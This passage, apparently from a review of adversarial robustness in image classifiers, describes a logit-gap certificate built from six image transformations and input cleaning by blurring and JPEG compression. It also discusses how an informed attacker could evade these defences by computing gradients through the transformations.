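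Their inequality also gives a guarantee that needs no extra runs on new images. The operator applies the six changes to a set of unlabelled images, records the largest value of √2 ‖Δ‖₂ for each, and sets a threshold that this value should exceed for at most about 5% of new images. A new image gets a certificate if its logit gap is above the threshold. The chance that an image gets a certificate and one of the six changes still flips its label is then at most 5%. This limit held in all 84 runs, and on average 23% of images got a certificate. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to set the threshold, which an attack violates. An attacker can also prevent an image from getting a certificate by narrowing its logit gap.

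Input cleaning uses similar changes to try to remove the perturbation. The operator blurs or compresses each image, then classifies the result. Kalita and Singh's tests on images with heavy random noise, which inflates confidence, provide some support for this approach. A check based on blurring alone ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. But in networks adapted from ImageNet, JPEG compression also changed the predicted label on 21.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and blurring changed it on 9.1%.

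An attacker who knows the cleaning step can also take it into account. The informed attacker in Kalita and Singh's study computed gradients through the rotation, brightness, contrast and blur. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker treated it as leaving the image unchanged. The same method would let an attacker search for a perturbation that still lowers confidence after cleaning, but none of the three studies tested cleaning against such an attack.
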